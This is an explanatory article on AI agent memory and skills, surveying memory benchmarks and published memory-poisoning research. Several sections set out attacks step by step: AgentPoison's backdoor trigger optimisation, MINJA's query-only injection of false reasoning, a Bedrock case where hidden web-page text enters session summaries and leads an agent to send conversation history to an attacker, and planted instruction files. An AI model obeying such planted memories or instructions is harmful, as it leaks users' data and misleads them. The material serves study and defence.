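Agents with file-based memory also differ in when the model reads the files. In OpenClaw, a personal agent, the model calls a tool to search its memory when a task seems to require it. Hermes, another personal agent, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. Before OpenClaw's runtime summarises older messages to save space, it can prompt the model to write anything important to the memory files.

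With search on request, the assistant begins the session of 2 April with nothing in its context to show that it has notes on Halden Paper. If the model doesn't search, or searches with the wrong words, the notes have no effect. But the store can grow large without taking up the context, and an outdated note does no harm in sessions that never retrieve it. With preloaded memory, the Halden note is present whether or not the model would have searched for it, but every preloaded note uses tokens in every session, and an outdated one can do harm in any of them. The preloaded copy also stays fixed for the session, so a note that Hermes writes at noon enters the system prompt only when the next session starts.

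The route by which a note reaches the model may also affect how much weight the model gives it, since models learn to rank the system prompt above tool results. Hermes puts a note that the model wrote last week in the system prompt, where it ranks with the developer's instructions, while OpenClaw returns it as a search result. The difference in weight may be small, given Ye and colleagues' results on the influence of style, but it matters if the note contains malicious instructions.

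### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval test

Developers of these systems mostly compared them on questions about long conversations. LoCoMo, a benchmark from 2024, uses conversations between two people about their lives. Chhikara and colleagues used ten of them, each with about 26,000 tokens and 200 questions. Some questions can be answered from a single message, while others need information from several sessions, involve dates, or require general knowledge as well as the conversation.

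Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LongMemEval*, objected that LoCoMo contains no conversations between a user and an assistant and doesn't test whether a system notices that a fact has changed. Their benchmark has 500 questions covering five abilities:

- finding a detail that the user or the assistant mentioned
- combining information from several sessions
- reasoning about dates
- using the latest version of a fact that has changed
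- declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer

In an example of the last of these, a user who has mentioned only a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank asks how many fish are in the 30-gallon one. Wu and colleagues also hid facts in conversations about other topics. For instance, a user might ask for help with car insurance and mention in passing that the car is new. The history for each question has about 115,000 tokens in the standard setting and 1.5 million in the harder one.

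Their experiments give a reason to doubt Mem0's approach. Reducing conversations to separate facts lowered accuracy overall because details were lost, although it helped with questions that combined several sessions. It worked better to store each exchange in full and use the extracted facts only to help the search find it.

### Memory against reading everything

Rasmussen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the whole conversation, a comparison missing from the MemGPT experiments, and asked it the same kind of questions. It scored 94.4%, slightly above the 93.4% that MemGPT's developers had reported, and Zep scored 94.8%. The conversations were so short that a memory system could improve little on reading them in full.

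Memory systems had mixed results on longer conversations. On LoCoMo, Chhikara and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini answered 72.9% of questions correctly from the full conversation and 66.9% with Mem0. With Mem0, 95% of answers arrived within 1.4 seconds instead of 17, not counting the model calls that wrote the memory. On LongMemEval's 115,000-token histories, GPT-4o scored 60.2% from the full history and 71.2% with Zep, which gave the model about 1,600 tokens per question. But on questions about what the assistant had said, the score fell from 94.6% with the full history to 80.4% with Zep.

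Each company tested its own system, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. The results still suggest that memory becomes more useful as the history grows too long for a model to read well. For these models, that limit was somewhere between 26,000 and 115,000 tokens.

### Benchmarks of agents at work

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use old information to carry out a task, which is harder than answering a question about a conversation. It contains 701 tasks, each split across separate sessions. An agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in the next. In other tasks, the agent plans a group trip as more travellers join, searches the web under a growing list of conditions, or works through a chain of results in maths or physics.

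In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested memory within one long task. They collected logs of agents that browsed the web, wrote software, queried databases or played games, and annotators wrote 12 questions about each log. Each memory system processed each log once, then answered the questions from what it had stored.

The table shows the average success rate across MemoryArena's five task types with GPT-5-mini as the agent, and accuracy on AMA-Bench with Qwen3-32B.

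| Memory | MemoryArena | AMA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | 16% | 51.8% |
| Embedding search over the original text | 20% | 42.3% |
| Letta (MemGPT) | 14% | 33.0% |
| Mem0 | 13% | 21.0% |
| A-MEM | – | 31.9% |
| AMA-Agent | – | 57.2% |

In both benchmarks, the systems that rewrite what they store did worse than a model that read the original record, and worse than simple search over the original text. Simple search's four-point lead over long context on MemoryArena is less reliable, because the 20 physics tasks count for a fifth of the average.

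The averages hide large differences between tasks. In MemoryArena's web searches, where the record of one subtask can exceed 120,000 tokens, the long-context agent succeeded in 6% of tasks, the agent with Mem0 in 24%, and one with plain keyword search in 28%. In group trip planning, no agent produced a plan that satisfied everyone. With partial credit for each condition met, long context scored 52%, Letta 35% and Mem0 24%. MemoryArena suggests two reasons: memory systems return fragments that are harder to reason over than a complete record, and the agent's model hasn't been trained to write good queries for them.

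Mem0's speed advantage also disappeared. Subtasks took 74 seconds on average with long context, 115 with Mem0 and 133 with Letta.

A memory system's performance also depends on the model that uses it. *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and every kind of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0% in partial credit. Models newer than GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, would probably score higher on both benchmarks. GPT-5.2 already answered 72% of AMA-Bench's questions correctly when it read the logs directly.

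Zhao and colleagues also measured where information was lost. In a simulated world of rooms and objects, they gave the model only the log entries it needed for each question. It answered 46% of the questions correctly from the original entries and 29% from A-MEM's stored version of them. When A-MEM had to find the entries itself, the score fell to 24%, so most of the loss happened during storage. HippoRAG 2, a graph memory, lost more during retrieval, when its score fell from 37% to 21%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the storage losses to compression methods designed for conversation, which contains a lot of repetition and small talk. In an agent's log, almost every line records a change that may matter later.

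AMA-Agent stores a graph of which actions caused which changes. When a search by meaning doesn't return enough, it can follow the graph or write a small script to search by keyword. It is the only system in the table that beat long context on AMA-Bench, though its developers also built the benchmark. Long context's accuracy fell considerably once logs passed 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's remained stable up to 128,000. AMA-Agent also had an advantage in actual tasks, at least in a text-based game, where the same model succeeded in 51.5% of attempts with AMA-Agent, 47.5% with long context and 30% with Mem0.

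### Failures that need no attacker

A stored fact can become false even if no message contradicts it. Suppose Halden Paper writes that it has sold its unpaid invoices to a finance company. The email doesn't mention bank details, but the account number in the assistant's memory is now the wrong one to pay. AAIF describes STALE, a benchmark of 400 such situations. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. Models were better at recognising that a fact was out of date than at acting on that recognition.

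Always preferring the latest entry doesn't solve the problem, because a recent guess may be less reliable than an older decision that someone approved. Deletion is difficult too. If Halden had sent the email about 14-day terms to the wrong customer, the manager could delete it, but the terms would remain in any fact, summary or note that a model had derived from it.

Merging fails when a model treats two different entities as one. If it matches Halden Print, an unrelated company, to Halden Paper, Graphiti combines them under one name and summary. Graphiti looks for duplicate facts only between the same two entities, which normally keeps suppliers' facts separate, but not once two suppliers have become one entity. Halden Print's 60-day terms could then replace Halden Paper's. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports that in HippoRAG and similar systems, many errors now come from extracting the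 entities rather than from searching the graph.

A check for duplicates can also block a correction. MemClaw's developers found that the duplicate check in their shared memory service for agents could reject a contradictory entry before it reached the code that resolves contradictions. "Halden Paper's terms are 14 days" differs from the 30-day entry by one number, so a check based on similarity could easily treat it as a copy.

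Models also store passing remarks as lasting preferences. AAIF gives the example of a user who chooses the programming language Python for one prototype, which is weak evidence of what they will want for the next project. In the office, the manager might say, "Pay Halden early this time, they're short of cash." If the extraction model stores "The manager prefers to pay Halden early", it has dropped the words that limited the request. In later sessions the agent will apply the preference to every Halden invoice, and each early payment will leave a new record that seems to confirm it.

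Developers can reduce this risk by storing each entry's source, date and scope, and whether the user stated it or the model inferred it. Headroom, a program that compresses context and stores memories, can assign a memory to a user, a session, an agent or a single turn, and it keeps earlier versions of facts that change. If a language model chooses the scope, it still has to detect words such as "this time", which limit a request to one occasion.

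## 2023 to early 2026: injected instructions that outlast a session

The mistakes with Halden Paper's payment terms happened without an attacker, but someone who wants the company to pay early, or to pay the wrong account, can cause them deliberately. The first demonstration of lasting injected instructions, in 2023, used only text that the agent would read, but it didn't include a success rate. AgentPoison, in 2024, included detailed measurements, but its attacker needed write access to the agent's memory. In 2025, the MINJA attack required only a user account. By October of that year, researchers had used a single web page to plant instructions in an agent on a commercial platform.

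### Surviving a reset

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and showed that an injection could survive the end of a session. They gave a GPT-4 chat application tools for searching the web, reading pages and handling email. They also added a simple memory, where the model could save text under a label and read it back. The demonstration had four steps:

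1. In the first session, the model read an injected prompt that led it to save part of the attack to memory.
2. The researchers reset the model, and it behaved normally again.
3. In a new session, the user asked the model to read the last conversation from its memory.
4. The model read the saved text and again did what the attacker wanted.

The attacker here only wanted the model to talk like a pirate, but a more harmful instruction could have been injected and saved the same way. The researchers prepared all the tool outputs in advance and ran the model at a temperature of 0, which makes it almost always pick the most likely next token. The experiment therefore shows that an injection can survive a reset, but not how often a model would save one.

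The attack also depended on the user asking for the old conversation. With many later agents, the user doesn't have to ask, because the runtime searches memory for every request or copies it into the system prompt at the start of a session. Greshake and colleagues noted that ChatGPT plugins could already save a conversation along with any documents retrieved during it. They also warned that an injection could spread between applications that share a memory.

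### AgentPoison: planted examples and a trigger

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker with much more access, who can add a few entries to the agent's memory or document collection and inspect the embedding model that the agent uses for retrieval. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic when another company hosts the memory, or when the collection comes from an unverified source such as Wikipedia.

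The attack also requires the user's request to contain a trigger, a short string of words. The agent then retrieves the planted entries, which look like records of past tasks, and copies the harmful action they contain. Without the trigger, the agent works normally. Security researchers call a hidden switch like this a backdoor.

Thousands of legitimate entries compete with the planted ones for a few places in the context. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a trigger x that moves any request into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The search minimises L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x), where

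L_uni(x) = −(1 / (N · |Q|)) Σ_n Σ_j ‖E(q_j ⊕ x) − c_n‖

L_cpt(x) = (1 / |Q|) Σ_j ‖E(q_j ⊕ x) − Ē(x)‖

Q is a set of sample requests q_1, q_2, …, q_j ⊕ x is the request q_j with the trigger x inserted, and E gives its embedding. The legitimate entries form N clusters with centres c_1 to c_N. L_uni is the negative of the average distance from the triggered requests to those centres, so minimising it moves the requests away from the legitimate entries. L_cpt is the average distance from the triggered requests to their mean, Ē(x), so minimising it packs them close together. λ sets the balance between the two aims. A further constraint makes the planted examples likely to produce the harmful action.

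The two-number embeddings from the Halden Paper example show the effect. The question about when to pay was at (2, 0), the note with the correct terms at (4, 3) and the note about printer toner at (0, 3). Suppose a trigger moves the question to (−4, 3), and the attacker has planted an entry at (−3, 4). The question's cosine is now 0.96 with the planted entry, 0.6 with the toner note and −0.28 with the correct terms, so the planted entry ranks first and the correct terms rank last.

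Chen and colleagues attacked three agents, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models. The table shows averages over four combinations of model and retrieval method.

| Agent | Legitimate entries | Planted entries | Tests that retrieved only planted entries | Tests with the harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| Health records | 700 | 2 | 98.4% | 61.6% |

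The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but this matches the success rate for the retrieval step alone. The attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6% of tests. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average, so ordinary use would reveal little of the attack.

Even 62.6% may overstate the effect of the planted entries. In one question-answering setup, a rival attack scored 44.4% for harmful results, although the agent retrieved exclusively planted entries in just 2.8% of tests. A mixture of planted and legitimate entries may have been enough to mislead the agent. The agent may also have made some of the errors anyway, since it answered only 59.6% of questions correctly without an attack.

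The evidence about retrieval is stronger. When Chen and colleagues left out L_uni, the share of tests that retrieved only planted entries fell from 98.9% to 65.6% for one version of the health-records agent and from 65.5% to 25.5% for one version of the question-answering agent.

The health-records agent started with four memories. Almost every attack that Chen and colleagues compared succeeded against a store that small, so they expanded it to 700. The number of legitimate memories later became central to a dispute over MINJA.

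### MINJA: an attack through ordinary requests

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced MINJA, short for memory injection attack, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker is a regular user who can only send requests and read the answers. The attack doesn't require writing directly to another organisation's memory store or inserting a trigger into another person's request, and few attackers can do either. It does require all users to share one memory, which Dong and colleagues say is common because agents benefit from having many past examples.

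The agents in their experiments store each request with the reasoning the model wrote for it. When a new request arrives, the runtime retrieves the three to five most similar past requests, along with their reasoning, as examples for the model to follow. In a hospital, an attacker might want questions about patient A to return the data of patient B, who takes different medicines. The attack goes as follows:

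1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B.
2. The model accepts the explanation. Its reasoning starts with the switch from A to B and continues with B's data, and the runtime stores the request and the reasoning.
3. The attacker repeats the question with less and less of the explanation. The runtime retrieves the earlier records as examples, so the model continues to make the switch.
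4. Eventually the store contains an ordinary question about patient A, paired with reasoning that uses patient B's data.
5. A doctor asks about patient A. The runtime retrieves the attacker's records because the questions are similar, and the model copies the switch.

Dong and colleagues call the switch a bridging step, because without it the model would have no reason to go from a question about A to data about B. The attacker shortens the explanation because the runtime compares requests, and the extra text would make the attacker's request less similar to the doctor's.

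The final record contains reasoning in the model's own words, in response to a normal question, and nothing in it shows that the attacker supplied the false premise. This is laundering, in which untrusted content passes through a trusted tool, summary or agent and the record of its origin is lost. One of the agents stores only tasks that the user judges it completed correctly, but this is a weak safeguard when the user is the attacker.

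For each kind of task, Dong and colleagues ran nine experiments with different pairs, such as two patients or two products. Injection success is the share of the attacker's requests for which the agent produced the reasoning the attacker intended. Attack success is the share of later requests from other users that led to the same false reasoning.

| Agent and data | What the attack changes | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
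|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | Patient | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, eICU | Medication | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | Product | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | Product | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | Answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | Answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

MINJA averages 98.2% for injection success and 76.8% for attack success. Other papers often cite it as having over 95% injection success and over 70% attack success. Injection success exceeds 95% in all six rows, but attack success exceeds 70% in only three. Attack success was lowest for swapping patients, perhaps the most alarming case.

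Performance on unrelated requests fell by less than 2 percentage points on average in the health and shopping tests. It fell by 10 points on the multiple-choice questions, where Dong and colleagues suspect that the planted records crowded out useful examples.

### What six legitimate memories changed

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argued that MINJA's figures came from idealised conditions, because an agent in use at a hospital would already have many legitimate memories. They repeated the patient swap with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using one pair of patients and 50 phrasings of the false explanation. They first attacked an empty store, then one with six legitimate memories, two about the targeted patient and four about general health questions. They also varied the number of attack requests and the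 number of memories the agent retrieved.

| Legitimate memories at the start | Attack requests | Memories retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

Six legitimate memories were enough to stop most attacks when the agent retrieved three memories. Doubling the number of attack requests didn't help the attacker, but having the agent retrieve more memories did. With six legitimate memories and four attack requests, an agent that retrieved ten memories probably read its whole store, including every planted entry.

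The Llama results show that a planted memory can be present without having any effect. The agent accepted almost all the injections in every setting, but when it retrieved three memories, it followed the legitimate examples instead. If a developer later raised the retrieval limit to improve the agent's answers, old planted memories could start to affect those answers.

The newer experiment differed from the original in ways that weakened the attack. Dong and colleagues used 15 attack questions for each pair of patients and shortened the explanation four times, while Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used two to four requests in total. The newer study also retrieved memories by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) instead of by embeddings. By this measure, a doctor's short question about patient A is closer to another short question about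 A than to one with a false explanation attached, so a different retrieval method could have given a different result.

In the original experiments, Dong and colleagues also tested the patient swap on a store that held legitimate records. They started with four and mixed 50 legitimate requests in with the attacker's, so their agent had far more legitimate memories than the six in the newer study. But none of those 50 requests mentioned the patient under attack.

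They also varied the number of legitimate requests. As it rose from 25 to 100, attack success for the patient swap fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. At 100 requests, it was still 88.9% for medications and 97.8% for shopping. Dong and colleagues suggest that patient questions are short and similar to one another, which makes the planted records harder to retrieve. The two studies agree that legitimate memories can weaken the attack, but the number of these memories seems to matter less than how closely they resemble the victim's request. In the office, a false record about Halden Paper would compete with many genuine exchanges, but there might be none to compete with a false record about a new supplier.

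Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a hospital with millions of records. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence with mathematical guarantees, includes a theorem that quantifies this dilution. However, dilution helps only if the old entries stay in memory alongside the new ones. A system like Mem0, which can delete a fact when a new one contradicts it, might replace the correct payment terms after a single false message, however many times the old terms had been used.

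The newer study also tested a defence that gives each memory a trust score before storing it. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate memories, including the legitimate ones, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash it gave 54 malicious entries the highest possible score.

### Attacks by outsiders

An outsider has no account and can't send the agent requests, but may be able to get it to read something. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind, Zombie Agents, in which agents that search the web store hostile instructions from the pages they read. The attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so even simple removal of duplicates would have stopped it.

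Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already shown in September 2024 that outsiders could plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, then a new feature. According to Akto's *Memory Poisoning in AI Agents*, he used a malicious document or web page, and the instructions affected every later conversation. Akto describes the case as data theft and as the first major real-world demonstration of memory poisoning. "Real-world" here refers to the product, since the attacker was a researcher.

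Rehberger also reported a memory attack on Google's Gemini. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot as products on which memory poisoning has been demonstrated. The article wrongly attributes MINJA's results to the models in the health-record study.

### Amazon Bedrock: from web page to system prompt

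In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which shows in more detail how content from a web page can get into an agent's memory. The team tested an agent on Amazon Bedrock, a platform for building AI applications.

When a session ends, Bedrock's memory feature has a language model summarise the user's goals and the agent's actions. The runtime can keep this summary for up to 365 days and adds it to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Unit 42 used the feature in a travel assistant that could manage bookings and read websites. Each user had a separate memory, so Unit 42's attack didn't need the shared store that MINJA requires.

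In the scenario, the attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a page about national parks and nearby airports. The page also contains hidden instructions for the model that will summarise the session, so the assistant answers the user's question normally. When the session ends, that model receives the full transcript, including the text of the page. The hidden text imitates the structure of the summariser's prompt, and the model includes the attacker's instructions in the summary. In a later session, the assistant follows them and uses its web tool to send the user's conversation history to the attacker's server.

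The memory write gave the attacker's text more authority, because text that was part of a web page in the first session became part of the system instructions in the next. The attacker changed only what one tool returned, and Yang and colleagues later used the same threat model for MemoryDojo.

Amazon told Unit 42 that customers can easily reduce the risk by turning on Bedrock Guardrails, the platform's safety filters, including the policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the filters would have stopped the attack. Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock didn't have a vulnerability and described prompt injection as an unsolved problem for language models generally. Unit 42's parent company sells a competing filter, so it and Amazon both had a commercial interest in how readers understood the result.

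### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Researchers at Cisco found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code and named it MemoryTrap. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler says the method has been disclosed and fixed. An attacker could influence the agent's persistent memory and other places from which it takes trusted instructions, and so affect its behaviour in later sessions.

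Habler warns that one poisoned memory can spread to other users' sessions and to subagents, helper agents that carry out part of a task. An agent that reads another's memory also takes in any hostile content stored there. He considers trust laundering, in which trusted and untrusted data are mixed, the most complex type of memory attack because the mixture looks like normal reasoning and is hard to trace. In the office, the invoice assistant might store a false account number from an email and pass it to a payment agent. The payment agent would receive the number from a colleague's system, with no sign that it came from a stranger.

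### Hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft (2026) published the first large count of attempts by others in February, in a report on what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prompt included in the link's web address. Along with any request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

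Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, which the companies used to promote their products. They also report that tools for the technique are freely available. Suppose the office manager clicks such a button on an accounting software company's website. Weeks later, the manager asks the assistant which accounting software to buy, and the assistant recommends that company because of an instruction the manager never saw.

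Microsoft counted prompts, so its figures show that real companies are trying to influence what assistants remember, but not how many assistants stored the instructions or gave different recommendations because of them.

A planted memory can also be a false fact, like the 7-day payment terms, instead of an instruction. TechRadar describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page falsely names a company as the official provider of emergency travel bookings. An assistant stores this as a fact. A month later, after the user's flight is cancelled, it recommends the company.

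### TrapDoor and agents' instruction files

In May 2026, the security company Socket reported a criminal campaign called TrapDoor that targeted agents' instruction files. According to Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026), the attackers published more than 34 malicious software packages, in over 384 versions and artifacts, on three public catalogues. The packages posed as developer tools and security scanners but were designed to steal cryptocurrency wallets and login credentials. They also planted modified versions of CLAUDE.md and of .cursorrules, its equivalent for the coding tool Cursor.

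According to Bitcoinist's account of Socket's findings, the attackers wanted the agents to run what looked like routine security scans, which would find secrets on the developer's computer and send them to the attackers. The reports show that the campaign planted the files, but not that any agent followed the instructions in them.

In MINJA and the Bedrock demonstration, a language model had to accept the attacker's text and produce the content that went into memory. In TrapDoor, malicious software wrote directly to the instruction file. This requires more access than an attack through a web page, because the developer must install a malicious package that lets the attacker run code. But the planted instruction file could keep influencing the agent after the developer removes the package, because the runtime rereads the file in each session. In 2026, attackers also put malicious instructions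 into skills in public registries, which likewise relied on people installing something that looked useful.

*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, November 2026) still described memory poisoning as something researchers were warning about. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, told O'Flaherty that an assistant may act on a planted memory weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. This delay makes real attacks hard to count. Someone who gets a bad recommendation in April has little reason to suspect a page that the assistant summarised in March, and if the memory doesn't include its source, an investigator may not be able to connect the two either.

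## From October 2025: skills as folders of instructions and code

An instruction file such as CLAUDE.md enters the context in every session, so each procedure a company adds to it uses tokens even when it isn't needed. In October 2025 Anthropic published Agent Skills, a format that keeps each procedure in its own folder and loads it only for matching tasks. Anthropic made the format an open standard on 18 December, and many other companies' agents can now load the same folders. Agent Skills are mostly prose, unlike Voyager's skills in 2023, which were programs the agent wrote for itself. According to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, most people who write Agent Skills are subject experts, not engineers.

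### What the folder contains

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. It starts with a header that contains a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The instructions follow the header, in whatever form the author likes. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents, and materials such as templates.

The finance department's invoice skill could be this folder:

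```
supplier-invoices/
├── SKILL.md
├── references/
│   └── disputes.md
└── scripts/
    └── due_date.py
```

Its SKILL.md might read:

```
---
name: supplier-invoices
description: Work out when the company must pay a supplier's
  invoice and tell the supplier. Use when someone asks about an
  invoice, a due date or a late payment to a supplier.
---
1. Open the supplier's email and find the invoice date.
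2. Look up the supplier's payment terms in memory.
3. Run scripts/due_date.py with the date and the terms.
4. Reply to the supplier with the due date.
```

If the supplier disputes an amount, read references/disputes.md first.
```

The runtime loads the folder in three stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure:

1. At the start of a session, the runtime copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. The model can see that there is an invoice skill, but not the instructions in it.
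2. The office manager asks when the company will pay invoice 1182. The model judges the skill relevant and reads SKILL.md with a file-reading tool or a shell command, which brings the instructions into the context.
3. Following the instructions, the model runs due_date.py with the date 3 March and terms of 30 days. The runtime executes the script and returns only its output, 2 April. Nobody has disputed an amount, so disputes.md stays on the disk.

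A script gives the same answer every time and uses fewer tokens than working out the date in prose. But as Anthropic's documentation explains, the script's code never enters the context, so the model runs it without reading it. If someone changed due_date.py to also copy the mailbox to another server, the script would still return only "2 April" to the model.

### The cost of fifty skills

The documentation puts a skill's name and description at about 100 tokens and its instructions at under 5,000. But *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of skills, reports a median of roughly 1,200 tokens for the whole SKILL.md file across about 767,000 public skills. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) gives even lower figures, about 50 tokens for the name and description and 500 for the file.

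The table uses these sizes to compare loading fifty skills whole with loading fifty descriptions and then reading one skill.

| Assumed size of each skill | Fifty loaded whole | Fifty descriptions, one skill read |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens of description, 5,000 of instructions | 255,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| 100 tokens of description, 1,200 for the whole file | 60,000 tokens | 6,200 tokens |
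| 50 tokens of description, 500 for the whole file | 25,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |

Staged loading saves 88% to 96% of the tokens in these examples. The saving depends on the model reading only the skills it needs, but in an experiment described below, agents with many skills often read far more.

### How the model chooses

Most runtimes let the model choose which skill to use, according to Agent Skills' developer guide *How to add skills support to your agent*. The model reads the list of skill descriptions and decides whether any of them fits the request. Users can also name a skill with a command, and the runtime then inserts its instructions directly.

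When choosing a skill, the model has only each skill's name and description. If the description were only "Helps with invoices", the model might not load the skill when the manager writes, "Halden are chasing us for money again." It might also load it for "Draft an invoice for our new customer", which mentions an invoice but needs a different procedure. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* recommends testing a description on about 20 requests, roughly half of which should trigger the skill. Because a model's choice can vary, it recommends running each request three times and checking whether the skill loads in more than half of the runs. It also recommends revising the description using 60% of the requests and testing it on the other 40%, to avoid a description that fits only the examples. Anthropic has automated this process and says it improved triggering for five of its six public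 document skills.

Models tend to skip a skill, even one with a good description, when the task seems possible without it. This does little harm if the skill only explains how to do something, but it matters more if the skill contains a company rule, such as a requirement to get approval for payments above a certain amount. An assistant that can answer a supplier without the skill may never read the rule.

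The guide also advises authors to make descriptions a little pushy and to list situations where the user doesn't name the subject. An attacker who wanted an agent to load a harmful skill would write the same kind of description. A description's wording gives the skill's author some influence over when the model reads the skill, much as a memory's wording affected its rank in Generative Agents.

### Skills, memory and the Model Context Protocol

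The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers these tools. A server for the company's accounting system might offer one tool that looks up an invoice and another that schedules a payment. The invoice skill could include instructions to look up the invoice first and to ask the manager before scheduling a payment.

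Memory supplies the facts that differ between suppliers or change over time. Because the assistant follows the invoice skill by looking up the payment terms in memory, nobody has to edit the skill when Halden Paper moves from 30 days to 14. If the finance department had written "Halden Paper: 30 days" in SKILL.md, the assistant would find 30 days in the skill and 14 in memory, and the format has no rule for which to use.

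A skill and the tools it explains often come from different places, and developers are trying to distribute them together. *Skills Over MCP* (Jones, 2026) describes a proposal to let MCP servers offer their own skills. The runtime would fetch a list of skill names and descriptions from the server, and the model would request a full skill when it needed one. In early experiments, models often ignored the skills and went straight to the tools, sometimes failing before they found the instructions. Telling models to read the skill first helped, but they complied less reliably as the context grew.

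Another approach puts a skill and a server in a single package. GitHub published the Agent Plugins 1.0 standard on 6 August 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) explains that developers could already publish the two together, but had to maintain a separate package for each agent.

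### Which agents use the format

When the format became an open standard, its website listed Cursor, GitHub, VS Code, Letta and several others as adopters. OpenAI was not listed, but Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, notes that by 20 December the company had added skills to the documentation of Codex, its coding agent. By April 2026, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 products, including Google's Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, and data tools from Databricks and Snowflake.

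The number of public skills grew even faster. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 in January 2026 and, later, just over 2 million for the revised version of their benchmark. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct skills is probably lower.

### SkillsBench: do skills help?

SkillsBench measures how much skills improve an agent's results. In each task, the agent gets a written request, the files it needs and a command line in an isolated computing environment. Automatic tests then check the result. The tasks include analysing laboratory data, reading company filings and detecting network intrusions. Li and colleagues estimate that 81 of the 87 tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour.

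The agent attempts each task both without skills and with a set of skills chosen for that task. The request never names a skill, so the agent has to find the right one. Skills can explain how to solve a kind of problem but can't contain the answer to the task. The researchers rejected submissions whose skills included commands from the solution, expected outputs, or file names specific to the task.

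The first version, from February 2026, tested seven combinations of model and runtime on 86 tasks. Jiang and colleagues report in their review of agent skills that curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. Skills that the agents generated themselves lowered it by 1.3 percentage points.

The revised version has 87 tasks and 18 combinations, with newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Curated skills raised the average from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points, which is about the same as before. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

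Self-generated skills did much worse than in the first version. Li and colleagues tested them on three models, each running in the same company's runtime. The agent first wrote skills with Anthropic's skill-creator, then attempted the task using only those skills.

| Runtime and model | Pass rate without skills | Change with curated skills | Change with self-generated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
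| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Some of these skills contained confidently stated mistakes. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, or wrote them instead of working on the task itself. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a model could write a useful skill under better conditions. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* describes a system that repeatedly revises a skill and checks the revisions on separate validation tasks, with consistent gains across 52 test settings.

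The gains from curated skills probably overstate what most skills would do for most users. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they gave the agent carefully chosen skills for the rest. A company that installs whatever it finds in a public catalogue can't assume that its skills will be as good or that its tasks will be ones where skills help.

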